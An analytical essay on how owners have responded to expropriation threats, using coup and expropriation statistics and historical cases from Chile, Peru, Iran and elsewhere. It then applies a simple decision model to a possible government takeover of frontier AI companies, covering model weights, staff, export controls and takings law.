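The expropriations in Iran, Guatemala and Chile are famous because the governments fell. Most others attracted much less attention, and many ended in a dispute over the price. Nobody appears to have compiled a list of every serious threat and what the owners did about it, which we would need to work out how often owners chose each response. But researchers have counted seizures of foreign companies and collapses of democratic governments, and these counts help to show how often owners might have brought a government down.

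### Counting expropriations

Most counts of expropriation start from a database by the business scholar Stephen Kobrin. He counted "acts", defining an act as the forced divestment of any number of foreign companies in one industry, one country and one year. Taking 200 tea estates in a year therefore counts as one act, while taking a bank and a mine counts as two.

Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, counted 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. More than 300 governments held power in those countries over the period, but 28 of them committed 374 of the acts, or 63 per cent. Those 28 averaged about 13 acts each, while the other governments averaged less than one.

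Kennedy calls these 28 governments mass expropriators because they took foreign companies in every major sector. Nineteen came to power through coups, revolutions or violent independence struggles. Another seven won elections or led popular independence movements. The other two, in Morocco and in Trinidad and Tobago, were under pressure from radicals and expropriated companies to win public support, and some analysts doubt that the foreign owners lost control. Nearly all of the 28 had the army's support when they began, so q, a coup's chance of success in the earlier model, was low.

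Expropriations were most frequent in the 1970s and fell sharply after 1980. Kobrin thought they fell partly because governments had already taken most of the important mines and oilfields by 1976. Officials had also become better at controlling foreign companies through regulation, and indebted countries needed foreign capital. Kennedy doubted that debt would restrain governments for long. He warned that seizures could return if lenders pushed countries into selling strategic industries to foreigners. Minor replied that foreign investors were buying only about a tenth of privatised companies, and he expected no large wave of expropriation soon.

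Expropriations became more common again after the mid-1990s but remained less frequent than in the 1970s. Mining and oil companies were the most exposed, and the timing of seizures followed changes in mineral prices.

These counts cover only foreign companies in developing countries, so they exclude India's landlords, Mexico's bankers and Britain's colliery owners. They start in 1960, after the seizures in Iran and Guatemala. They also include only completed seizures, so they omit threats that a government dropped, such as Labour's plan to nationalise sugar.

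### Why the counts do not give a coup rate

Dividing the five countries in Dube and colleagues' study of CIA plots by the 598 acts of expropriation does not give a meaningful estimate (0.8 per cent) of the share of expropriations that led to coup attempts.

One coup can remove a government that committed many acts of expropriation. If Allende's government had committed the average of 13, dividing one coup by 13 acts would give a rate of 8 per cent, even though the government fell. Dube and colleagues chose their countries because the CIA had plotted there, so we cannot tell from their sample how many expropriating governments faced no plot. Only the plots in Cuba, the Congo and Chile fall within the period Kennedy's count covers, and that count excludes domestic owners, who did much of the plotting in Brazil.

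It makes more sense to count governments. Chile's is the only one of Kennedy's 28 (about 4 per cent) for which the evidence described earlier shows owners supporting a coup. This is a low estimate, because historians have not studied owners' conduct under most of the other 27 as closely.

Coups had removed about seven of the 28 leaders by the end of 1985: Sukarno in Indonesia, Milton Obote in Uganda, Allende in Chile, Yakubu Gowon in Nigeria, Velasco in Peru, Salim Rubai Ali in South Yemen and Gaafar Nimeiri in Sudan. Assuming that owners supported all of these coups gives a high estimate of 25 per cent.

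Coups supported by owners probably overthrew between 4 and 25 per cent of mass expropriators. The true figure is likely near the bottom of that range, because several of the seven leaders were overthrown by fellow officers who had their own grievances. The range does not include failed plots, and it is weak evidence about governments that took only one industry.

Seven of the 28 leaders came to power mainly through elections or peaceful independence movements: Allende, Sirimavo Bandaranaike in Sri Lanka, Indira Gandhi in India, Kenneth Kaunda in Zambia, Michael Manley in Jamaica, Julius Nyerere in Tanzania and Sékou Touré in Guinea. Only Allende lost power in a coup, a rate of 14 per cent that one more coup would have doubled.

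A coup that followed an expropriation might have happened anyway. Minor used published data to repeat an earlier study of 50 developing countries that had linked expropriation to political violence. He found that changes in violence explained at most 6.5 per cent of the variation in expropriation. In 35 of the countries, violence was lower in 1968–76, when the study measured expropriation, than in the decade before. Economic trouble, especially unstable export earnings, predicted expropriation better. Minor suggests that a bad economy leads to both expropriation and political instability, so some of these governments would have been in danger even if they had expropriated nothing.

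### How democracies ended after 1980

Another approach is to start with democracies that collapsed and ask who was responsible. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016) does this for 1980 to 2008, using two standard datasets. One classifies each country as a democracy or a dictatorship, mainly by whether voters can replace their rulers. The other, Polity, scores countries from −10 to 10, and the study treats a fall below 6 as the end of a democracy.

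The researchers wrote a short history of each collapse and sorted the collapses into three groups. They called a collapse an "elite reaction" if the government was redistributing wealth, or under pressure to do so, and someone overthrew it or restricted democracy in response.

| Type of collapse | Democracy-or-dictatorship dataset | Polity |
|---|---|---|
| Elites resisting redistribution | 6 of 25 (24%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |
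| Populists promising more redistribution | 3 of 25 (12%) | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Other causes, such as rivalry within the army | 16 of 25 (64%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |

Elites resisting redistribution were therefore responsible for a quarter to two fifths of the collapses. Property owners must have been responsible for a smaller share, because the definition of an elite reaction is broad. It covers Burundi in 1996, where an army dominated by the Tutsi minority took power from a Hutu president during a civil war, and Armenia in 1995, where the elected president gave himself more power while people protested about politics and a failing economy. Bolivia in 1980 fits the theory better. A right-wing general seized power after Hernán Siles, a left-wing politician backed by the miners' union, won an election, but the general's regime was also deeply involved in cocaine trafficking.

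The percentages measure the share of collapses that came from elite resistance, not how often redistribution caused a collapse. Suppose 100 elected governments redistributed wealth and elites overthrew six of them, while another 19 democracies collapsed for other reasons. Elites would be responsible for 24 per cent of the collapses, but they would have overthrown only 6 per cent of the governments that redistributed wealth.

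The share may have been higher before 1980. The study leaves out the peak years for expropriation and the South American coups of the 1960s and 1970s, which inspired much of the theory. Haggard and Kaufman (2012) point out in *Inequality and Regime Change* that dictators of the left and right could use Cold War rivalries to get help from abroad, so owners seeking a foreign backer probably had a better chance during the Cold War than after it.

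Haggard and Kaufman also tested the prediction by Boix and by Acemoglu and Robinson that rich people turn against democracy where inequality is high, because they have most to lose there. Democracies collapsed more often in countries with more unequal incomes, but usually not because rich people had turned against them. Of the collapses in the Polity dataset between 1980 and 2000, 14 were in countries that ranked in the most unequal third by at least one of three measures. Only five of these involved a conflict over redistribution, and in one of the five, Ghana in 1981, a populist took power by promising more redistribution. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, also describe the evidence on inequality from the era of military coups as mixed.

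### Redistributive taxes and coups

Slater, Smith and Nair, in *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown*, used data on 139 countries from 1972 to 2007 and found that where redistributive taxes were higher, military coups were less common and democracies were less likely to collapse. This is the opposite of what we would expect if redistribution often drove the rich to support coups. Authoritarian takeovers also did not systematically reduce redistribution from the rich, although we would expect them to if the rich had been behind them. The study's evidence from Southeast Asia supports the same conclusion.

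This does not mean taxing the rich prevents coups. A government needs honest officials and good records to collect much money from the rich, and a government with both can probably control its army too. Slater and colleagues themselves blame weak states for the collapse of democracies. A government that expects a coup may also avoid taxing people who could pay for one.

Taxes are also much milder than expropriation. In the earlier model, a permanent 30 per cent tax on the profits from a holding worth 100 would leave it worth about 70 to its owner, whereas backing a coup was worth only 20. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary redistribution seldom provokes coups, but much weaker evidence about what owners do when a government threatens to take everything.

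### Sixteen cases compared

None of these studies records what individual owners did. The table shows this for 16 of the cases described earlier, counting business associations as well as individual owners and companies.

"Yes" means there is good evidence that at least some of the owners responded this way. Capital flight also counts as "yes" if a lot of money left the country during the threat, even if nobody knows whose it was. "No" means that the dispute ended through ordinary politics, the courts or an agreement, and that the accounts used here don't report the response. A question mark covers all other cases.

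Asset stripping here includes dividing the property or selling it early. Lawful resistance means lawsuits, public campaigns, bargaining, boycotts or business strikes. An alliance means seeking the protection of a party, a ruler or a foreign government. The last column includes money, propaganda and lobbying that supported a coup or organised violence, whether or not they affected the outcome.

| Case | Capital flight | Asset stripping | Lawful resistance | Alliance | Coup or violence |
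|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, land, 1919–22 | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
| France, Popular Front, 1936–37 | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Mexico, oil, 1938 | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | ? |
| South Korea, land, 1946–50 | ? | Yes | ? | ? | No |
| Britain, sugar, 1949–51 | ? | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| India, landlords, 1950–52 | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
| Iran, oil, 1951–53 | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guatemala, land, 1952–54 | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
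| Brazil, land and refineries, 1961–64 | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zambia, copper, 1969 | ? | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| Chile under Allende, 1970–73 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sweden, wage-earner funds, 1975–91 | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No |
| France, banks and industry, 1981–82 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
| Mexico, banks, 1982 | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peru, banks, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
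| Venezuela, idle land, 2001–02 | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Yes |
| **Total "Yes"** | **5** | **5** | **13** | **8** | **6** |

Some of these entries are debatable. Iran counts as a "Yes" for coup support only because of the British government's role as Anglo-Iranian's main owner, and Guatemala only because of United Fruit's lobbying and publicity. Without these two, the last column would have four cases instead of six. Mexico's oil companies get a question mark because many Mexicans suspected them of paying for a general's revolt in 1938, but the evidence is weak. In France, some industrialists gave money to a far-right group that was planning a coup in 1937, though fear of expropriation may not have been their reason.

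The totals for capital flight and asset stripping are probably low mainly because these responses are hard to document. Both columns have 11 question marks and no "No". Lawsuits and campaigns leave records such as judgments and posters, but an owner who sends money to Geneva or stops repairing a barn tries to leave none. If historians could see every bank account, capital flight might well be as common as lawful resistance.

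Owners supported coups or violence in six of the 16 cases, or 38 per cent, well above the range of 4 to 25 per cent for the mass expropriators. This is mainly because historians write much more about coups than about quiet settlements. If owners supported a coup in five of every 100 threats, and all five became famous but only a tenth of the other 95 did, a collection of famous cases would contain five coups and about ten other cases. Coups would make up a third of the collection, even though the true rate was 5 per cent.

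Only two of Kennedy's 28 mass expropriators, Allende and Kaunda, appear in the table. Most of the others governed in Africa, Asia or the Middle East. Seven of the table's 16 cases, including four of the six cases of coup support, come from Latin America, where the United States was a nearby and often willing patron.

The table also has no column for owners who simply complied, as most of Britain's colliery owners and Taiwan's landlords did, although compliance may have been the most common response.

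## When owners turned to force

In the earlier model, backing a coup became an owner's best option only when several things went wrong at once. Six conditions seem likely to push owners towards force: property they cannot move, little or no compensation, closed courts and elections, sympathetic army officers, an outside patron, and a threat that spreads from one industry to most owners. The evidence is strongest for sympathetic officers, who seem necessary for a coup to succeed, while the other five conditions at most raise the odds.

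The table compares eleven cases, with columns ordered from the condition with the strongest evidence to the one with the weakest. "Partly" covers mixed cases and losses that owners only feared.

| Case | Owners backed force | Friendly officers | Outside patron | Immobile property | Most owners threatened | Low compensation | Closed courts and elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1919–22 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
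| Iran, 1951–53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Brazil, 1961–64 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Chile, 1970–73 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Venezuela, 2001–02 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Mexico, oil, 1938 | Unproven | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
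| Bolivia, from 1952 | Failed revolts | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, from 1946 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Taiwan, 1953 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Peru, from 1969 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Owners had allies in the army in the first six cases, the same six in which force brought down a government, though in Venezuela for only two days. The match is partly circular, because historians often infer officers' views from their actions. Bolivia, Japan and Taiwan provide a better test, because the army's position there was clear before the land reform began.

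### Landlords without an army

Bolivia's landowners could no longer rely on the army when they lost their land. In April 1952 a nationalist party, helped by armed police and tin miners, defeated the army in three days of fighting. The new government dismissed many officers and let miners and peasants keep their rifles. It nationalised the three largest tin companies that October and decreed a land reform in August 1953, by which time peasants had occupied many estates. It promised the landowners bonds as compensation, but inflation soon made them worthless.

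Some landowners supported revolts by a right-wing party, the Bolivian Socialist Falange, in 1953 and 1959, but both failed quickly. Desperate owners may therefore try force without the army, but they are unlikely to win. The Bolivian landowners also had no foreign backer, since the United States gave its aid to the government. When a rebuilt army took power in 1964, its leader, General René Barrientos, relied on peasant support and let the peasants keep their land.

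In Japan, the Allied occupation had disbanded the army before parliament passed the main land reform law in October 1946. The state bought about a third of the country's farmland at prices that inflation quickly made trivial. Landlords went to court, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1953. They then lobbied the governing party, and in 1965 parliament voted them extra payments.

Taiwan's landlords faced a Nationalist army from mainland China that had killed thousands of Taiwanese in 1947, including many local leaders. The landlords therefore had good reason to keep quiet when the government bought their land in 1953. They also got better terms than Japanese landlords. The government paid 70 per cent of the price in bonds tied to the value of crops and 30 per cent in shares of state companies. The Nationalists had done little to enforce their own land laws on the mainland, where many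 of their officers and officials came from landowning families.

### Chile and Peru

The neighbouring governments of Allende in Chile and General Juan Velasco in Peru both took large estates, banks and American-owned mines. Military officers overthrew Allende's government with support from business, while Velasco's government was itself run by officers.

Velasco's land reform became law in June 1969. It covered holdings above 150 hectares on the coast and above 15 to 55 hectares in the highlands, depending on the area. The state could also take mills, machinery and animals, which Chile's law left to the owner. Time's *Latin America* reported that the government would pay cash for installations and 20-year bonds for land. The government based the price on the value owners had declared for tax. Albertus cites an estimate that owners received about 10 per cent of the land's 1967 market value,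 with bonds making up nearly three quarters of the payment. Inflation had made the bonds almost worthless by the end of the 1970s, and the government did not take its first definite steps towards paying the remaining bondholders until 2014.

The courts offered no help. A new land tribunal treated expropriation as an administrative decision that it had no power to review. The rule changed in 1974, but plaintiffs lost 80 per cent of the 501 cases decided.

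In the earlier model, an owner who has a 95 per cent chance of losing an estate worth 100, and would be paid a tenth of its value in compensation, can expect 14.5 from complying. A coup would be worth more to the owner if it had more than about a 46 per cent chance of success. Peru's richest families collected money to bribe officers and support General Manuel Odría's 1948 coup.

By 1969 Peru's landowners could no longer count on the army. Officers had spent part of the 1960s putting down land invasions and a guerrilla revolt, and many had decided that the landowners had caused the unrest. They also resented Pedro Beltrán, a leader of the landowners' association, who as prime minister had ordered the military's staff college to stop teaching nonmilitary subjects.

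General José Benavides, the agriculture minister, might have helped the landowners. He was a wealthy landowner himself and a former president's son, and he opposed the reform. McClintock, in *The Ambiguity of Peru's Third Way*, recounts that Velasco forced him to resign, announced the law 12 days later and sent military officials into the big sugar estates the next day, so the owners had no time to strip them of assets.

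Other landowners had more time but misread the danger. Officials told them that the reform would raise output and encourage private enterprise. Many divided their estates to get below the size limit, often with the agriculture ministry's approval, and some in the highlands sold their livestock. Early in 1971 the government banned these divisions retroactively. It then began taking farms below the limit too, for instance when an owner had failed to provide social security benefits on time.

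The medium-sized landowners did not defend the largest ones, who they thought were the only targets. By the time the government targeted medium-sized estates too, the largest landowners had lost theirs and had no reason to help. The medium-sized landowners protested through their association, and in May 1972 the government seized its buildings and closed it.

McClintock attributes the Peruvian landowners' weak resistance to confusion and division among them. Surprise can explain why nobody rebelled in 1969, but not why landowners still had not revolted by 1972, when the government's direction was clear. *A Decade of Military Policymaking in Peru* describes how Velasco used an image of united armed forces to push through reforms that had little support. If the forces had looked divided, the owners would have known whom to approach.

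Fellow officers overthrew Velasco in August 1975, but they were not acting for the landowners. His successor, General Francisco Morales Bermúdez, promised not to depart from the reforms by "one millimeter". Land expropriations peaked in 1976, and Morales Bermúdez never gave the estates back.

### The outside patron

The Chilean owners also had American support, which the Peruvian owners lacked. President Nixon plotted against Allende but negotiated with Velasco, who had seized an oil company owned by Standard Oil of New Jersey within days of taking power. In 1974 Peru agreed to pay $76 million, which Washington would distribute among American companies. Washington had less to fear from Peru's anti-communist officers than from Allende's government, and it had no obvious opposition to support in Peru. *International Capitalism and the Peruvian Military Government, 1968-1978* argues that international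 constraints did not become a real problem for Peru during Velasco's radical years.

Mexico in 1938 and Iran in 1951–53 make a closer comparison, since both took oilfields from foreign companies that responded with a boycott. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised not to intervene in Latin America and wanted Mexico's friendship as war approached. Britain could do little so close to the United States. In Iran, the British government owned most of the company and wanted Mossadegh gone. Mexico's army answered to the party that had come out of the revolution, whereas many Iranian officers were loyal to the Shah.

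Events within Iran are better evidence, because the company and the dispute stayed the same while the American president changed. In 1951 Britain considered seizing the Abadan refinery by force but dropped the idea when President Truman would not support it. The coup came seven months after Eisenhower replaced Truman. Mossadegh had also lost important allies by then, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation.

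A patron can make up for a lack of allies in the army. Guatemala's officers had not planned to remove Arbenz, but they would not fight an invasion they believed the United States was behind. Having a patron makes owners more likely to turn to force, but it is not necessary, since Italian and Venezuelan owners did so without one.

American help became harder to get after 1974. That December, after press reports about the CIA's work in Chile, Congress passed the Hughes–Ryan Amendment, which barred the agency from spending money on covert operations abroad unless the president found them important to national security and reported them to congressional committees. The Church Committee published its findings on Chile a year later, and in February 1976 President Ford banned political assassination. In 1977 Richard Helms, the former CIA director, pleaded no contest to charges that he had failed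 to testify fully to Congress about Chile.

A company that asked for a coup now ran a greater risk that Congress and the newspapers would find out. When Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in January 1976, Exxon, Shell and the other companies accepted about $1 billion in compensation and signed contracts to provide technical help.

Covert action did continue. In the 1980s President Reagan's administration armed rebels against Nicaragua's Sandinista government, mainly to fight communism. Congress cut off military aid to the rebels in 1984, for two years. The new rules probably explain only part of the decline in coups backed by foreign companies. Expropriations also became less common after 1980, and companies could more easily turn to political risk insurance and international arbitration.

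### Property that cannot move

Every owner in the table had property that was hard to move, so the table cannot show whether immobility matters. The earlier comparison of sixteen cases suggests that it might. Large sums left the country in five of them, and Chile is the only one of those five with good evidence that owners also backed a coup.

*Landowners and Democracy* (Albertus 2017) provides a larger statistical test, covering 3,214 country-years (one country observed for one year) since 1930. It measures landowners' importance by the share of families who worked in farming without owning land, which ranged from 0.1 per cent in the United States in the early 2000s to 73 per cent in Iraq in the early 1950s. An increase in this share of about 31 percentage points, or two standard deviations, was associated with an estimated 24 per cent rise in the likelihood that a democracy would collapse.

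The link was strong in the 1,085 country-years before 1974, but Albertus detected none in the 1,465 after it. Splitting the data at other years between 1968 and 1980 made little difference.

Boix argues that landowners opposed democracy because they could not move their wealth. If so, they should have opposed it less in countries that let money cross the border freely, but Albertus found no such difference. This is only weak evidence against Boix's theory, because the data on limits to moving money across borders start in 1970 and miss most of the period when landowners were a danger to democracy.

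Landowners' fear of dictators explains the change better. Powerful landowners stopped being a measurable threat to democracy in countries whose neighbours had recently redistributed land, and in countries with a civil war. Albertus lists Peru's land reform among those that alarmed landowners elsewhere. Landowners had less reason to ask their own generals for help after seeing the military take estates in Peru.

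Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, studied 3,157 country-years from the 1950s to 2004. They found that a democracy with a middling level of land inequality was 3.7 percentage points more likely to collapse in a given year than one with very little. Moving from a middling to a very high level added about eight more points. If a democracy with very little land inequality had a 1 per cent risk of collapse each year, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a decade, while one with a middling level would have a 62 per cent chance.

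Income inequality had no clear effect in this sample or in a longer one starting in 1820. This fits Ansell and Samuels's view that a new business class has reason to fear both high taxes and rule by landowners.

Their paper was a preliminary draft. Its largest estimate is imprecise because few democracies have had very unequal land ownership. They measured land inequality mainly by how common family farms were. Albertus tried a similar measure and found it did not predict whether democracies survived. Neither study identifies who brought down the democracies that failed. Immobile property probably makes owners more willing to fight, but the evidence is not strong enough to conclude that they fight only when their property is immobile.

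### A threat to most owners

Owners have little reason to take risks over a threat confined to another industry, but a wider threat gives them a common cause. Chile's stock market shows how quickly a threat can spread across industries. Allende's programme concentrated on the mines, banks, large estates and monopolies, but Girardi and Bowles found that shares fell in every industry after the election. Prices fell 22 per cent on the first day of trading and had fallen 49 per cent by the end of the month. Of the 128 companies whose shares traded in that time, 124 lost value. Average falls by industry ranged from 34 to 45 per cent.

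The election result surprised investors. Girardi and Bowles used surveys to estimate that wealthy people in Santiago had given Allende about a 14 per cent chance of winning. Because share prices already reflected that risk, Girardi and Bowles estimated the election's full effect on prices at 0.486/(1 − 0.137), or about 56 per cent.

Neither an industry's wage costs nor its sensitivity to economic growth helped predict how far its shares fell. Girardi and Bowles conclude that investors feared for private ownership itself. Share prices rose 80 per cent after the coup, or 67 per cent adjusted for inflation, all on the first day of trading.

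Panic may explain some of the uniformity, since investors bought shares in only 32 of 167 companies on the first day after the election. Companies paid unusually large dividends around the election, which suggests that shareholders first tried to get their money out. The truck owners and shopkeepers did not stop work until two years later.

Peru's government threatened almost as many owners, but one group at a time, so each group could hope to be spared until its turn came. It assured the fishmeal companies that they would stay private, took them in 1973, and seized Lima's daily newspapers the following year. The governments of Iran and Guatemala each threatened the owners of only one kind of property, but fell anyway because a foreign government was willing to intervene. A widespread threat therefore seems to help domestic owners act together, but a government can fall without one if a foreign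 government intervenes.

### Compensation and closed politics

Low compensation matters a great deal in the model, but the cases provide little evidence that it leads owners to use force. Bolivia, Japan and Peru paid landowners very little, and the owners did not bring down any of the three governments. Iran was willing to discuss compensation, yet its government was overthrown in a coup. Zambia and France paid well and faced no violence from owners, but there may be other reasons for this. The mining companies had no allies in Zambia's army, and French owners could hope to win the next election. No two cases differ only in compensation, so its effect can't be isolated. Better payment probably makes force less likely, but this conclusion rests mainly on theory.

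Owners in Italy, Brazil, Chile and Venezuela backed force while courts and elections still worked, so a lack of lawful options does not explain their choice. Peru's junta held no elections, kept expropriation out of the courts for years and took over the press, yet the landowners did not rebel. A government that can do all this usually controls the army, so a coup is least likely to succeed when owners have run out of lawful options.

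Owners may care less about whether elections are held than whether they can win one in time to save their property. In March 1973 Allende's opponents won about 55 per cent of the vote for Congress. But they needed two thirds of the Senate to remove him, and the next presidential election was not due until 1976.

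## How frontier AI differs from land, mines and factories

Most of an estate's value is in its land, which cannot be moved and can still grow crops after the owner leaves. An AI company's value depends on several assets that behave very differently when a government tries to take them.

### What a government would be taking

| Asset | Can the owner move or copy it? | Can the owner withhold or destroy it? | How fast it loses value | Use to a government without the staff |
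|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copied in hours | Yes, by cutting off access or deleting every copy | Within months | Can run the current model, but would struggle to improve it |
| Chips and data centres | Chips slowly, buildings not at all | Easily switched off, harder to destroy | Chips over several years, buildings and power lines over decades | High, if another AI company takes them over |
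| Staff | They move themselves | They can resign or slow down | As research moves on | None |
| Customer contracts | Only if customers agree | Customers can leave | Within months of the model falling behind | Some income until customers switch |
| Shares | Sold in days once listed, but the company stays put | No | With the rest of the company | Votes and dividends |

Model weights are computer files. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) puts the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fit on a few ordinary disks at one byte each. If a government copies a company's weights, the company still has them and loses only its exclusive use of them. Competitors can also imitate a model without its weights by training their own models on its answers (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*).

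A seized model would not stay valuable for long. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that models lose value within months, as newer ones appear, and that free competitors are a few months behind. If a model lost half its value every six months, a government that won it after a two-year lawsuit would get a sixteenth of what the model was worth when the suit began.

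*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier AI company, argues that the staff are the hardest part of a lab for a government to take. The company's know-how is spread among a few researchers, many of them already rich, and California law lets them join a competitor whenever they like. The government could replace the chief executive, but it could not make a researcher work 80 hours a week. It might also be unable to use the model as it wished, because a model's refusals to do certain tasks are part of its weights, and removing them takes further training.

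Schneier and Sanders are less worried about losing staff. They want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the market abandons them, pay researchers civil service salaries and let anyone who is dissatisfied leave. That might work after a crash, when few other companies could pay more. If the government seized a thriving company, competitors would probably hire its best people within weeks.

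The hardware is the part of frontier AI most like a factory, but AI companies rent much of it. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing disclosed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). A government that took over the company would therefore take on its rent too. jhallard thinks that if the government seized a data centre instead, another AI company could be using it within weeks.

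Anthropic's customers paid it $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They could switch to a competitor if Anthropic's model fell behind or the government started deciding who could use it.

Even if the government bought all of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it might not control the company. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders' company will hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A separate trust generally chooses a majority of the directors. To gain control, the government would have to take these special rights as well, or command Anthropic by law.

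### Limits on leaving

Model weights are easy to copy, but an American owner can't easily take the business abroad. A Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 temporarily required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 or Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

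On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the rule for Mythos (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export at all. A court might take months to decide that question, but the order took effect at once.

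A company that moved abroad would also need chips. A rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for qualifying companies with American headquarters. Such a company can equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but would probably lose the exception if it moved its headquarters there. The same rule abolished an export category for model weights that the government had never enforced. Sending weights abroad may now need no licence, though the department could require one by issuing another letter.

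Few countries could host a frontier AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Large data centres also need power connections, which can take years to get. Anthropic has about $131 billion in cash that it could move, by Mowshowitz's account, but its computing commitments are about six times as large.

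Selling to a foreign buyer is no easier. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign takeovers and some smaller stakes in technology companies, and the president can block a deal on security grounds. In 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chipmaker Qualcomm for $117 billion.

Staff face the fewest barriers to moving abroad, since the US government cannot stop an American researcher from taking a job in London. It has more power over foreign researchers, who may need its permission to stay, but sending them home would help its competitors. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop the export of strong encryption software, but it had largely given up by 2000 because people had already published the knowledge behind it. Woodward and Rogoyski think researchers who move abroad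 could weaken controls on AI in the same way.

### What the government would have to pay

Justia's *Just Compensation*, a guide to the case law, explains that the Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to pay market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The rule covers contract rights and trade secrets as well as land and machines. In the earlier model, the compensation share, c, should therefore be close to 1.

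Several details could make the payment smaller than an AI owner expects:

- Courts measure what the owner loses, whatever the government gains. If a company's weights are worth $50 billion to it and $500 billion to the Pentagon, the Pentagon owes $50 billion.
- Owners cannot claim for speculative uses. An AI company's share price includes hopes for products that nobody has invented, so its lawyers and the government's would argue about how much of the price to count.
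- The government need not pay for value that it created itself. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that it did not owe the full market price of a tugboat whose value had risen because of its own wartime needs. The same reasoning might apply to an AI company whose shares had soared on military orders.
- Customers may get nothing. The Court held in 1923 that when the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, it owed no compensation to a buyer whose contract the steelmaker could no longer fulfil.

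If the Pentagon copied a model for its own use and the company kept selling it to everyone else, the company might lose little more than the revenue from a military contract. Land is different because the state cannot take a field and also leave it with its owner.

The law on government seizure of trade secrets is unsettled. Musser explains that companies protect model weights mainly as trade secrets, since copyright requires a human author and patents seldom apply. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in 1984, but only one federal appeals court has struck down an entire law for taking them. Courts have also let governments take some property in emergencies without paying for it, and a government that seized a model would probably claim an emergency.

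A government might try to make a licence conditional on handing over property. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to let officials take part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest. But in the 1984 case it had accepted that the government could require pesticide makers to give up trade secrets in return for a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. In a dispute over AI models, the company would rely on the raisin ruling and the government on the pesticide ruling.

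The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that taking half a company's shares is a taking even if Congress calls it a tax. Its author opposes both Sanders's and Trump's plans, but thinks that pressuring companies into handing over stakes, as the Trump administration did with Intel, is less clearly unconstitutional. If that is right, the Constitution protects owners best against open seizure, and governments may turn to pressure instead, where c could be much lower. Owners can also challenge a seizure that Congress has not authorised. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War.

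### Three AI owners in the model

The earlier model can be applied to a founder, a company that owns data centres and a pension fund with a small stake in a listed AI company. The numbers are again invented:

- Each holding is worth 100 before the threat.
- There is a one in five chance (p = 0.2) that a law like the Sanders bill takes effect.
- The law would leave each owner with 45. The owner keeps half the company, but that half loses a tenth of its value because the public directors have aims other than profit. This has the same effect on the owner as a c of 0.45.
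- A campaign costs 1 and halves p, except that the pension fund is too small to affect p.
- A coup has a 1 per cent chance of success (q = 0.01) and costs 5 to support. If it fails, the owner loses another 100 in other property and freedom.

Complying is then worth 100 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.55), or 89. The value of leaving varies more among owners. The founder has to sell the shares, and buyers who know about the threat will pay only 89. The shares cost the founder almost nothing, so federal and California taxes could take about 37 per cent of the price, leaving 56. The data-centre owner can sell the chips for 40 but gets nothing for the buildings. The pension fund pays no tax, and selling costs it 1.

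| | Founder | Data-centre owner | Pension fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Leave | 56 | 40 | 88 |
| Campaign | 93.5 | 93.5 | 88 |
| Back a coup | −103 | −103 | −103 |
| Best choice | Campaign | Campaign | Comply |

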